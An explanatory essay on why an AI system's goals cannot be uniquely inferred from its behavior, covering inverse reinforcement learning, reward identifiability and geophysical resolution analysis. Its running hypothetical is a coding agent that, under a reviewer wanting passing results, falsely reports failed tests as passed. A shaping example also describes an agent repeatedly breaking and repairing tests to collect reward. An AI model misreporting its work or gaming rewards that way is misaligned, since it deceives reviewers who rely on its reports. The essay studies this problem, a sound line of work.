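# Non-uniqueness when inferring an AI system's goals from its behavior

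## Why might the same behavior point to many different goals?

An inverse problem is the task of working out causes from their observed effects. A CT scan is a familiar example. The scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions, detectors on the far side measure how much each beam has weakened, and a computer works out what arrangement of tissue would have weakened the beams that way. Inferring an AI system's goals from its behavior is also an inverse problem, because an investigator sees what the system did and tries to work out what its behavior was directed at.

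Inverse problems often have more than one answer, and better instruments do not always help. Coherent diffraction imaging, a method for picturing very small objects, records the intensity of the wave that a sample scatters. Moving the sample sideways does not change this intensity, so even a perfect detector could not recover the sample's position (Bednarski and Roith, 2025, *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*). Inferring goals from behavior raises a similar difficulty, because an agent can do the same thing for several reasons.

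### A coding agent and its reviewer

Take a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision. It changes some code, runs the tests and writes a report for a human reviewer. In every recorded run where tests failed, the agent reported the failures truthfully. The reviewer, who wants to know about failures, approved of these reports. If the agent had claimed that the tests passed, the reviewer would have found out and disapproved.

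An agent that truthfully reports failures to a reviewer may value honesty, in which case it would report them to anybody. It may instead value the reviewer's approval and report truthfully because that earns approval. It may also value both, in any proportion. Nothing in the agent's recorded runs favors one of these explanations over the others.

An agent's goal is whatever its behavior is directed at. Its behavioral record is the finite set of situations in which someone has observed it, together with what it did in each. The forward map takes a goal to the behavior it would produce. The inverse problem is inferring the goal from the record, and its solution set contains all the goals that fit the record equally well.

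We can describe each candidate goal by two weights: *h* points whenever the report is truthful, and *a* points whenever the reviewer approves. Pure honesty is *h* = 1, *a* = 0. Pure approval is *h* = 0, *a* = 1. An agent that cares mostly about honesty might have *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3. Let the forward map be as simple as possible, so that the agent writes whichever report earns more points. In the recorded situations a truthful report earns *h* + *a*, and a false one earns nothing. All three goals therefore give 1 point to the truthful report and 0 to the false one, and all three predict the record perfectly. More runs of the same kind would not help, since each of them tests the sum *h* + *a* again and never the two weights separately. (The solution set grows a good deal larger once we admit goals with other ingredients.)

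### Hadamard's conditions

In 1902, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions for a mathematical problem to be well-posed: a solution exists (existence), there is only one solution (uniqueness), and the solution changes continuously with the data, so that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution (stability). A problem that violates any of these conditions is ill-posed. In *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, Li (2026) extends these conditions from physics to the study of human behavior, and much of that analysis also applies to goals.

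No solution exists when none of the candidate goals reproduces the record. Suppose the agent once claimed that failing tests had passed, although the reviewer was as vigilant as ever. No mixture of honesty and approval produces that report under the simple forward map. Li connects this kind of failure with a misspecified model. Here, the list of candidates may be too short (perhaps the agent also values finishing quickly), or the forward map may be wrong (perhaps the agent sometimes makes mistakes). An investigator can guarantee that a solution exists by admitting a goal that gives zero points to everything. Every report is equally good under that goal, so it fits any record, and the investigator learns nothing from the fit.

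The example as it stands has no unique solution. Li calls this observational equivalence, meaning that incompatible explanations have all the same observable consequences. Even if the investigator could measure exactly how strongly the agent prefers the truthful report, the measurement would give only one equation, *h* + *a* = 1, for two unknown weights. The lecture notes *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) use such a system, with more unknowns than measurements, as their elementary example of non-uniqueness. Li argues that conservation laws partly protect physics from this problem by restricting the possible answers before any data come in, and that the social sciences have no equivalent. Inferring the goals of AI systems seems to resemble the social sciences in this respect, unless knowledge of how developers trained a system can also restrict the possible answers.

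Stability can fail even when the solution is unique. Suppose the investigator adds a second measurement, with a reviewer whose approval counts for 99% of the usual amount. The equations *h* + *a* = 1 and *h* + 0.99*a* = 1 have exactly one solution, *h* = 1 and *a* = 0, which is pure honesty. But if a one percent error makes the second measurement 0.99 instead of 1, the solution becomes *h* = 0 and *a* = 1, which is pure approval. Numerical analysts measure this sensitivity with the condition number, which limits how many times larger the proportional error in the answer can be than the proportional error in the data. For these two equations it is about 400. Bednarski and Roith regard instability as the most difficult of the three failures. In goal inference it is probably also the easiest to overlook, because the calculation returns a single definite answer with no sign of trouble.

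### Markov decision processes

The coding agent's choice between two reports is a single decision, but most agents make long series of decisions in which early steps affect what is possible later. The standard mathematical description of such a series is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the system can be in, and a set of actions the system can take. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. ("Markov" means that nothing earlier in the history matters.) A reward function assigns a number to each step, with higher numbers being better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the general form, in which this number may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

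The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 point two steps away counts as 0.81. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions that maximize the expected total of discounted rewards.

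In these terms, the coding agent starts in the state "tests have failed" and can give either a truthful report or a false one. The transition rule describes how the reviewer responds. A truthful report leads to the state "approved" and a false one to "disapproved", and the run then ends. The reward is *h* if the report was truthful, plus *a* if the next state is "approved", so *h* depends only on the agent's action, while *a* depends on the reviewer's response. In the recorded runs, a report is approved exactly when it is truthful, so we can't tell from the record how much of the reward comes from honesty and how much from approval.

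### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for AI safety, describes it as a mapping from a reward function to behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses that mapping by inferring a reward function from a policy or from samples of behavior. In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of a self-driving car merging into a crowded freeway. Engineers can use recorded trajectories of cars on entry ramps to infer how drivers weigh safety against speed, instead of specifying the trade-off by hand.

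Inferring goals from behavior requires a behavioral model, which is an assumed form of the forward map from reward to behavior. Skalse and Abate find three such models throughout the IRL literature. The simplest assumes that the observed policy is optimal. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes by assuming that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect after that action if it acts optimally from then on. A larger β means fewer mistakes. Maximal causal entropy assumes that the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

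The coding example remains ambiguous even if we allow for mistakes by the agent. With β = 5, an agent that gets 1 point for the truthful report and 0 for the false one reports truthfully 99.3% of the time, whether the point comes from honesty, approval or some of each.

Researchers knew about the ambiguity from the start. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the costs that the controller was minimizing. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the question into machine learning and, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), already noted that the problem is ill-posed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They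 used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that this set is large, and it always includes the all-zero reward. To get a single answer, they added a rule of thumb that picks the reward function that makes the observed policy stand out most from its alternatives. The rule yields an efficient algorithm, but it is the researchers' own assumption and is not derived from the observed behavior.

The reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behavior, as Cao and colleagues stress, so the ambiguity does not come from a shortage of data. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) observe in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, only changes the units, much as one can state a price in dollars or cents. Two reward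 functions that differ only in this way lead to the same choices in every possible environment. The ambiguity between honesty and approval is not harmless, because those goals lead to the same choices in the environment where someone watched the agent but to different choices elsewhere.

### When the reviewer prefers a false report

Suppose the agent moves to a new team, where the reviewer has a release date to meet and would rather read that all tests passed. A truthful report of failures now gets disapproval, and a false report gets approval. Only the transition rule of the Markov decision process has changed, and the agent's reward function is the same as before. The truthful report earns *h* points and the false one earns *a*.

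| Goal | Recorded runs: truthful / false | New reviewer: truthful / false | Report to the new reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (*h* = 1, *a* = 0) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | truthful |
| Approval (*h* = 0, *a* = 1) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | false |
| Mostly honesty (*h* = 0.7, *a* = 0.3) | 1 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.3 | truthful |

Goals that were indistinguishable in the record now predict opposite behavior. Under the noisy model with β = 5, the approval-seeking agent's share of truthful reports falls from 99.3% to 0.7%. A wrong inference also does the most harm here, because a team that inferred honesty from the record will rely on the agent when its reports are almost all false.

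Economists know the problem well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of the Danish car market. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past data reveal little about how Danes would behave under a low tax. The economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to predict behavior at other tax rates. If the inferred preferences are wrong, those predictions could be wrong too. Cao and colleagues make the general point that a reward function that fits the observed policy is enough to imitate an agent in its current environment, but predicting its actions in a changed environment may require knowing its actual rewards.

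### A description of behavior or a cause of it

When people attribute a reward function to a system, they may be describing its behavior compactly, by saying that it acts as if it were maximizing that quantity. They may also mean that the system has an internal goal, a structure inside it that causes the behavior. Ng and Russell had a use for both meanings. They hoped that IRL would help to model human and animal learning, and they also valued the reward function as a "parsimonious description of behavior" (quoted in Rawat and Rust) from which engineers could build a capable agent.

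For many purposes, inferred preferences only need to describe the agent's behavior. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The model can be useful for this even if drivers have nothing like those parameters in their heads. Skalse and Abate similarly note that if the aim is to copy a demonstrator, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's true intentions as long as they help with the copying. They must match if the aim is to understand what motivates the agent.

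Rawat and Rust also show that a reward function can fit behavior perfectly while only restating it. If each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, the reward exactly reproduces any observed behavior under the noisy behavioral model they use. For the coding agent, this reward is about −0.007 for truthful reports and −5 for false ones. Because it is built from the old frequencies, it also predicts 99.3% truthful reports for the new reviewer, which is badly wrong if the agent is after approval.

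A claim about an internal goal goes beyond describing behavior, so it can be false even when it fits the behavior. For example, the honesty reward and the approval reward both perfectly fit the record of a program that only copies the test log into its report, yet the program represents neither the truth nor the reviewer. Claiming that a trained model seeks approval would mean that something inside it tracks how the reviewer is likely to react, and that changing this mechanism would change the report. A record of truthful reports is compatible with that mechanism, with one that tracks whether the report is accurate, or with neither. Whether a system must have one determinate goal at all is a separate question.

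## How many reward functions fit the same behavior?

The coding agent's goal had only two weights, *h* and *a*, and the record fixed their sum. A general reward function has a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, which lets many more goals produce the same behavior. To see how much ambiguity remains even with perfect data, suppose an investigator watches the agent in one environment for as long as necessary and counts how often it takes each action and what state follows. Cao and colleagues point out that if every state and action keeps recurring, these frequencies converge to the agent's true policy and the environment's true transition probabilities. If the investigator also knows the discount rate and the right behavioral model, any remaining ambiguity comes from the inverse problem itself.

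### The cone of rewards for an optimal policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with an agent that acts optimally and a reward that depends only on the current state. In each state, let action 1 be the one the agent takes. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The policy is optimal if the agent could never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so this comparison depends only on the values of the possible next states. For the policy to be optimal, action 1 must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

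Values are themselves sums of rewards, so we can write this condition in terms of rewards alone. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it as follows, for every state *s* and every action *a* other than action 1:

(*P*₁(*s*) − *P*ₐ(*s*)) (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹ *R* ≥ 0

Here *R* is the list of rewards, one for each state. *P*ₐ(*s*) is the row of probabilities that action *a* leads from *s* to each state, *P*₁ is the table of these rows for action 1, and *I* is the identity matrix. The factor (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹ converts rewards into values. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n*(*k* − 1) inequalities.

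The all-zero reward satisfies every inequality, because both sides are then 0. Any other constant reward does too, since it also makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together, so the solutions form a convex cone. Geometrically, each inequality restricts rewards to one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the cone is the region that satisfies all of these restrictions.

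An example with two states shows this. Suppose a software project is in state A when some test fails and in state B when all tests pass. At each step, a coding agent can leave the project as it is or switch it to the other state by repairing or breaking something. The discount rate is 0.9. If the agent always repairs a failing project and then leaves it alone, the value of B is *R*(B) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*R*(B), and the value of A is *R*(A) + 9*R*(B). Both inequalities require B to be worth at least as much as A, which reduces to *R*(B) ≥ *R*(A). The cone is therefore half of the plane. Writing the reward for A first, it contains (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 1000) and (−50, −49).

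Some policies have much smaller cones. If the agent switched the project back and forth forever, A and B would have to be worth the same, so only constant rewards would fit. Komanduru and Honorio treat such borderline cases separately, because a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can make the problem unsolvable or give it many more solutions. They also show that if one reward makes the observed policy strictly better than its alternatives, infinitely many do, and these are not all multiples of one another.

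### Potential shaping

We can also explore the solution set from the inside, by starting with a reward that fits and asking how it can change without changing the behavior. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a change of this kind, now known as potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, its potential, and replace the reward *R* with

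*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose the original reward in the software project is 1 point for every step that begins with all tests passing. The new reward also adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. With Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points. Staying in B adds 9 − 10 = −1, and moving from B to A adds 0 − 10 = −10.

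| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A (tests keep failing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B (repair) | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Stay in B (tests keep passing) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to A (breakage) | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Someone describing these rewards in words would probably call them different goals. Under the original reward, the agent values having the tests pass for as long as they do. Under the new one, it values repairing the project, is indifferent to whether the tests continue to pass, and dislikes breaking them. But an agent that repairs the project and then leaves it alone earns the same total under both. The original reward gives it 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points, and the new one gives it 9 points immediately and nothing afterward.

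The totals match because the shaping terms cancel. Over a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, they add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After *t* steps only γ^*t*Φ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀) is left, and its first term goes to zero as *t* grows. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of a run by −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent does. A run loses 10 points if it starts in B and none if it starts in A. The value of every option in a given state changes by the same amount, so the best option is still the best.

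This argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same states and discount rate. If runs can end, the final state's potential has to be zero, or the agent could gain by choosing how to finish. If runs never end, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. For instance, a potential of −10 in every state adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point to every step.

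Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can make an agent act suboptimally. They were interested in this because engineers often add extra rewards to guide a system during training. If an engineer adds the 9-point bonus for repairs to the original reward but leaves out the matching penalties, an agent starting from B still earns 10 points in total by leaving the project alone, but about 48 by repeatedly breaking and repairing the tests. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

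### Redistribution over next states

Potential shaping cannot turn the honesty goal into the approval goal, because its terms depend only on the states before and after a step and never on the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a change that can. An agent chooses its action, but the environment determines the next state, so when the agent compares actions it needs only the average reward of each. Two reward functions differ by S′-redistribution (S′ stands for the next state) if every action in every state has the same expected reward under both:

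E[*R*₁(*s*, *a*, S′)] = E[*R*₂(*s*, *a*, S′)]

Suppose the coding agent's reviewer approves 80% of truthful reports and no false ones. An honesty goal gives 1 point for a truthful report and 0 for a false one. An approval goal that gives 1.25 points for each approved report has the same expected rewards, 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 for a truthful report and 0 for a false one. The approval goal gives 1 point less than the honesty goal for truthful reports the reviewer rejects and 0.25 points more for those the reviewer approves.

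With the original reviewer, who approves every truthful report and no false one, the two goals differ only on steps that never happen. The honesty goal gives a point for a truthful report that the reviewer disapproves of, and the approval goal gives one for a false report that the reviewer approves. Both steps have probability zero, so their rewards don't affect the expected reward, and S′-redistribution allows those rewards to take any value. Unlike potential shaping, S′-redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, which change with a new reviewer.

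### Three theorems about behavior

Skalse and colleagues use these changes to work out exactly how much each kind of data says about the reward. Their first theorem concerns the Q-function, the expected total reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) after each action. The Q-function determines the reward up to S′-redistribution. In other words, two rewards have the same Q-function if and only if they differ in that way. The proof rests on the equation

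E[*R*(*s*, *a*, S′)] = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γE[*V*(S′)]

The Q-function and its corresponding policy determine every term on the right side of the equation, and therefore the expected reward of each action. The equation does not depend on how that reward is distributed across the possible next states. The same is true of the "soft" Q-function, which includes the bonus for random choices in the maximum causal entropy model.

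Investigators can normally observe a system's behavior but not its Q-function. The theorem still matters because all three standard behavioral models compute the policy from a Q-function, and a policy can't contain more information about the reward than the Q-function it was computed from. So no amount of behavior generated by these models in the recorded environment can distinguish a reward for honesty from one for approval.

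The second theorem is about optimal policies. These determine the reward only up to an optimality-preserving transformation, which allows far more freedom. To apply one, pick any number Ψ(*s*) for each state to serve as its new value. Then choose new rewards such that

E[*R*₂(*s*, *a*, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(*s*)

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all others. In the software project, let Ψ(A) = 5 and Ψ(B) = 0. A repair must then earn exactly 5 points, and keeping the tests passing must earn exactly 0. Leaving a failing test alone can earn anything below 0.5, and breaking the tests anything below −4.5. A penalty of 5 points for breakage will do, and so will a penalty of 5 million, because an agent that never breaks the tests gives no clue to how bad it considers breaking them.

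This theorem assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action it never takes must then be strictly worse than the ones it takes, which rules out the all-zero reward whenever the agent avoids some action. Without the assumption, an action the agent avoids could be as good as the ones it takes, so the all-zero reward fits again, as it does under the inequalities for the cone.

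The third theorem is about agents that make mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping. A maximum causal entropy policy leaves the same ambiguity, even though the two models generally predict different behavior from the same reward.

### Why mistakes are informative

It may seem odd that we can learn more about an agent's goal from an agent that makes mistakes than from a perfect one. The reason is that the frequency of the mistakes reveals how strong a preference is. A perfect agent that prefers the truthful report by 0.2 points, by 1 point or by 2 points gives it every time. With β = 5, a Boltzmann-rational agent gives it 73.1% of the time in the first case, 99.3% in the second and 99.995% in the third. For any two actions *a* and *b* in the same state,

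*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *b*) = (1/β) log [π(*a*|*s*) / π(*b*|*s*)]

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. An investigator who knows β can therefore turn relative frequencies into differences in points. Potential shaping survives because it lowers the *Q* of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), which leaves the differences alone.

For the coding agent with its original reviewer, perfect behavior shows only that *h* + *a* is greater than zero, which leaves half of the plane of possible weights. If 99.3% of the agent's reports are truthful, only the line *h* + *a* = 1 remains. That line still contains strange goals, such as *h* = −2 and *a* = 3, which describes an agent that dislikes telling the truth but wants approval more.

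Mistakes also help by taking the agent to more states. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action some of the time, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, whereas an optimal agent may never enter some of them. Skalse and colleagues note that the optimal agent's behavior then hardly limits the rewards in those unvisited states, except that they can't be so high that the agent should have gone there.

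This extra information depends on the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues make this point about people who compare pairs of behaviors and sometimes choose the worse one. If their errors follow the Boltzmann formula, we can infer from the comparisons how much better one behavior is, whereas from error-free comparisons we can infer only which is better. Many other kinds of error would not provide this information. For example, if an agent made a false report in 1% of cases regardless of the stakes, we could not infer the strength of its preference. The investigator must also know β, since doubling β and halving every reward gives the same policy. Mistakes may also be rare. If the agent reports truthfully 99.3% of the time, a thousand runs contain only about seven false reports from which to estimate the preference.

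For the maximum causal entropy model, Cao and colleagues give a recipe that produces every fitting reward, provided rewards depend only on the state and action. Choose any function *v* of the states and set

*R*(*s*, *a*) = (1/β) log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(S′)]

Each choice of *v* gives exactly one reward that fits the policy, and *v* is then the agent's value function, including the bonus for randomness. For example, the coding agent has β = 5 and reports truthfully 99.3% of the time. Its run ends after the report, so *v* is zero afterward. If *v* = 0 before the report, the truthful report earns −0.001 points and the false one −1.001. If *v* = 1.001, they earn 1 and 0, which are the figures we started with. If *v* = 11.001, they earn 11 and 10. The difference is always 1 point, but the policy does not determine how high the two rewards are. For the same reason, in longer series of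 decisions, an investigator cannot tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

### Counting dimensions

Suppose the coding agent's runs follow one another without end, and it chooses between two actions in each of three states: "tests have failed", "approved" and "disapproved". A reward function has one number for each triple of state, action and next state, or 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers. A Boltzmann-rational policy gives two probabilities in each state, but they sum to one, so only one is independent. The policy's three independent numbers fix three combinations of the 18 rewards and leave 15 dimensions free.

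The transformations in the theorem account for all 15. For each of the six pairs of state and action, S′-redistribution can change three numbers as long as it preserves one weighted average, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 free dimensions. Potential shaping adds three more, one for the potential of each state. We can add the two figures because the only potential shaping that is also an S′-redistribution is the one that changes nothing. To be both, a potential shaping would need every potential to equal 0.9 times an average of other potentials. The potential furthest from zero can only satisfy this if it is zero, so all the potentials must be zero.

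The same reasoning works for any finite environment. Write |*S*| for the number of states and |*A*| for the number of actions. A reward function has |*S*|²|*A*| numbers, and a Boltzmann-rational policy fixes |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) combinations of them. The number of free dimensions is

|*S*|²|*A*| − |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) = |*S*||*A*|(|*S*| − 1) + |*S*|

where the first term on the right comes from S′-redistribution and the second from potential shaping. The proportion that the policy fixes is always less than one in |*S*|, so it shrinks as environments grow. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function has 40,000 numbers, and perfect knowledge of the policy fixes 300 combinations of them.

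In every case of interest, infinitely many reward functions fit the behavior, so the dimension of the set they form is more informative than their number. For example, the line *h* + *a* = 1 contains as many pairs of weights as the whole plane, in the mathematical sense that the two infinities are equal. Yet an investigator who has narrowed the plane to the line has learned something, and the fall in dimension from two to one reflects that.

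The number of dimensions is still a crude measure of how many rewards fit. If an optimal agent has a single best action in each of the three states, the rewards that fit its policy fill a region with all 18 dimensions. The policy rules out many rewards, but only through inequalities, which don't reduce the dimension. The dimension falls only when actions tie, because each tie adds an equation. An optimal agent that is indifferent between its two actions in all three states gives three equations and leaves 15 dimensions, the same as a Boltzmann-rational agent.

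Skalse and Abate offer another measure, the diameter of the solution set, which is the greatest distance between any two rewards in it. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the 15-dimensional set has an infinite diameter. But they argue for distances that ignore potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive rescaling, because these never affect how a reward ranks policies in the given environment. Under such a distance, the same set has a diameter of zero.

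### Simpler reward functions

Much of the ambiguity comes from allowing the reward to depend on the next state. Many researchers use simpler reward functions, and the counts then look quite different. For three states, two actions and a maximum causal entropy policy, they are:

| Reward depends on | Numbers in the reward | Fixed by the policy | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, action and next state | 18 | 3 | 15 |
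| State and action | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| State only | 3 | at most 2 | at least 1 |

S′-redistribution has no effect if rewards depend only on the state and action. The three free dimensions are the three values of *v* in Cao and colleagues' recipe.

If rewards depend only on the state, the remaining freedom varies with the environment. Adding the same constant to every state's reward never changes the behavior, and in some environments that is the only freedom left. Suppose the agent in the two-state software project repairs failing tests 90% of the time and leaves passing tests alone 90% of the time. With β = 5, any state-only reward that fits this behavior must make a step in B worth 0.49 points more than a step in A, so only the constant can vary. Some behavior fits no state-only reward. Under such a reward, how strongly the agent prefers to be in B next depends only on the values of A and B,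 so the preference must be the same in both states. An agent that repaired failing tests 90% of the time but left passing tests alone only 60% of the time would therefore fit no state-only reward.

Cao and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from the same state. The condition fails for an agent that strictly alternates between coding and reporting, since no state leads to both kinds of state. Adding 0.9 points to every coding state and subtracting 1 point from every reporting state then does not change the agent's behavior, because each gain of 0.9 cancels the next step's loss of 1, which is discounted to 0.9.

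Considering only simpler rewards leaves fewer candidates but may exclude the true goal. A state-only reward can't express honesty unless the state includes a record of what the agent wrote. A reward on states and actions can give a point for a truthful report, but it can represent the approval goal only by the approval each report is expected to win. With the original reviewer, that expected approval is also 1 point for the truth and 0 for a falsehood, so the two goals become the same function and the ambiguity between them is no longer counted. Skalse and Abate stress that replacing a reward by its average is valid only for one set of transition probabilities. If the reviewer starts to prefer false reports, the average for the approval goal changes, and the simplified reward is correct only if the agent valued honesty.

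## Which features of a goal does the record determine?

Infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behavior and still share features. Every pair of weights on the line *h* + *a* = 1 gives the coding agent 1 point for a truthful report that wins approval, so an investigator can know this total without knowing either weight. Geophysicists worked out how to find such shared features in the late 1960s, when they faced the same difficulty in studying the Earth's interior.

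### Local averages of the Earth

George Backus and Freeman Gilbert studied how much a finite list of measurements reveals about the Earth's interior. Each measurement was a single number describing the whole planet, such as its mass, its moment of inertia (resistance to changes in rotation) or the frequency of one of its natural vibrations. Density can vary continuously with depth, so a model of the Earth has infinitely many unknowns, but the measurements provide only finitely many equations. They concluded in 1967 that the set of models fitting such data is "either empty or infinite dimensional" (quoted in Zaroli 2021, *SOLA tomography in a nutshell*).

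Backus and Gilbert therefore looked for averages that are the same in every model that fits the data. Zaroli gives the example of the speed of seismic shear waves 321 km below Paris. No finite set of data determines the speed at that exact point, because a model that fits could have any value there. But the average speed over a large enough region around the point may be the same in every model that fits.

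To see where such averages come from, suppose that measurement *i* responds to an unknown property *m* at each radius *r* with sensitivity *K*ᵢ(*r*):

*d*ᵢ = ∫ *K*ᵢ(*r*) *m*(*r*) d*r*

Now multiply each measurement by some number *x*ᵢ and add the results:

Σ *x*ᵢ*d*ᵢ = ∫ *A*(*r*) *m*(*r*) d*r*, where *A*(*r*) = Σ *x*ᵢ*K*ᵢ(*r*)

The function *A* is the averaging kernel, a weighted sum of the sensitivities. The left side depends only on the measurements, so the right side has the same value for every model that fits the data. If *A* integrates to 1, the right side is a weighted average of *m*, and if *A* is also concentrated around one depth, that average is local.

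A planet's mass and moment of inertia give a small example. With the planet's radius as the unit of length, and ignoring constant factors, the mass is the integral of the density times *r*², and the moment of inertia is the integral of the density times *r*⁴, which gives more weight to the outer layers. Subtracting the second integral from the first and multiplying by 7.5 gives an average of the density with the kernel 7.5(*r*² − *r*⁴). This kernel is zero at the center and the surface, and peaks 71% of the way out from the center. The two measurements therefore determine a broad average of the density at middle depths, but not the density at any single depth.

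### Sharper averages have larger errors

Real measurements contain errors, and the average combines them using the same multipliers *x*ᵢ. If the errors are independent and measurement *i* has standard deviation σᵢ, the variance of the average is Σ *x*ᵢ²σᵢ². A narrow kernel usually requires large multipliers of opposite signs. These cancel the unwanted parts of the sensitivities, but they increase the variance because each multiplier is squared. Backus and Gilbert (1970) showed that the errors of local averages grow as the averages become more local, and explained how to find the shortest length scale that keeps the error below a chosen limit.

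UCSD's *A brief look at resolution analysis*, a set of course notes from the University of California, San Diego, explains how to choose the multipliers. For a target radius *r*₀, it measures the width of the kernel by its spread:

*S* = 12 ∫ (*r* − *r*₀)² *A*(*r*)² d*r*

The factor 12 makes *S* equal to the width of the kernel when the kernel is flat over an interval centered on *r*₀ and zero elsewhere. The investigator then minimizes a weighted sum of the spread and the variance, requiring that *A* integrate to 1. Changing the weights gives every compromise between a sharp average with a large error and a blurred one with a small error.

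Suppose the target in the small example lies 66% of the way from the center to the surface. An investigator who uses only the mass gets a kernel with a spread of 1.1 planetary radii, and a 1% error in the mass causes a 1% error in the average. Adding the moment of inertia reduces the spread to 0.4 radii, but independent 1% errors in the two measurements then cause an error of about 3% in the average.

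With many measurements, the averages can be far more local. Zaroli describes a study of the mantle below Southeast Asia that used 27,070 seismic travel times. The target averages, each centered on one of 4,310 points, covered regions whose horizontal radius ranged from 200 km where the data were dense to 1,000 km where they were sparse.

### The resolution matrix

If the unknown is a short list of numbers, we can do the same analysis with matrices. Let the coding agent have a third possible motive, and give it *c* points whenever it completes its task. Its goal is then the list *m* = (*h*, *a*, *c*). In some recorded runs the agent chose between a truthful and a false report, and in others between completing a task and abandoning it. Suppose the reviewer's approval depends only on the report. Under the noisy behavioral model, the frequencies of the agent's choices give two measurements, *h*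 + *a* and *c*. In matrix form, *d* = *Gm*, where *d* is the list of measurements and

*G* = [1 1 0; 0 0 1]

with a semicolon between rows. Each row of *G* plays the part of a sensitivity *K*ᵢ.

A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the space of goals and gives each one a singular value, the factor by which the measurements respond to a step in that direction. Here, the direction (1, 1, 0), in which honesty and approval grow together, has the singular value √2, and the direction (0, 0, 1) has the singular value 1. The direction (1, −1, 0), which trades honesty for approval at equal rates, has the singular value zero. It spans the null space, so an investigator can move the inferred goal any distance along it without affecting the fit.

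Since *G* has no ordinary inverse, the standard way to estimate *m* uses a generalized inverse, *G*⁺ = *G*ᵀ(*GG*ᵀ)⁻¹, which picks the shortest list of weights that fits. With perfect data, the estimate is *G*⁺*d* = *G*⁺*Gm*. The product *R* = *G*⁺*G* is the resolution matrix, and it shows how each estimated weight depends on the true ones:

| | True *h* | True *a* | True *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated *h* | ½ | ½ | 0 |
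| Estimated *a* | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Estimated *c* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

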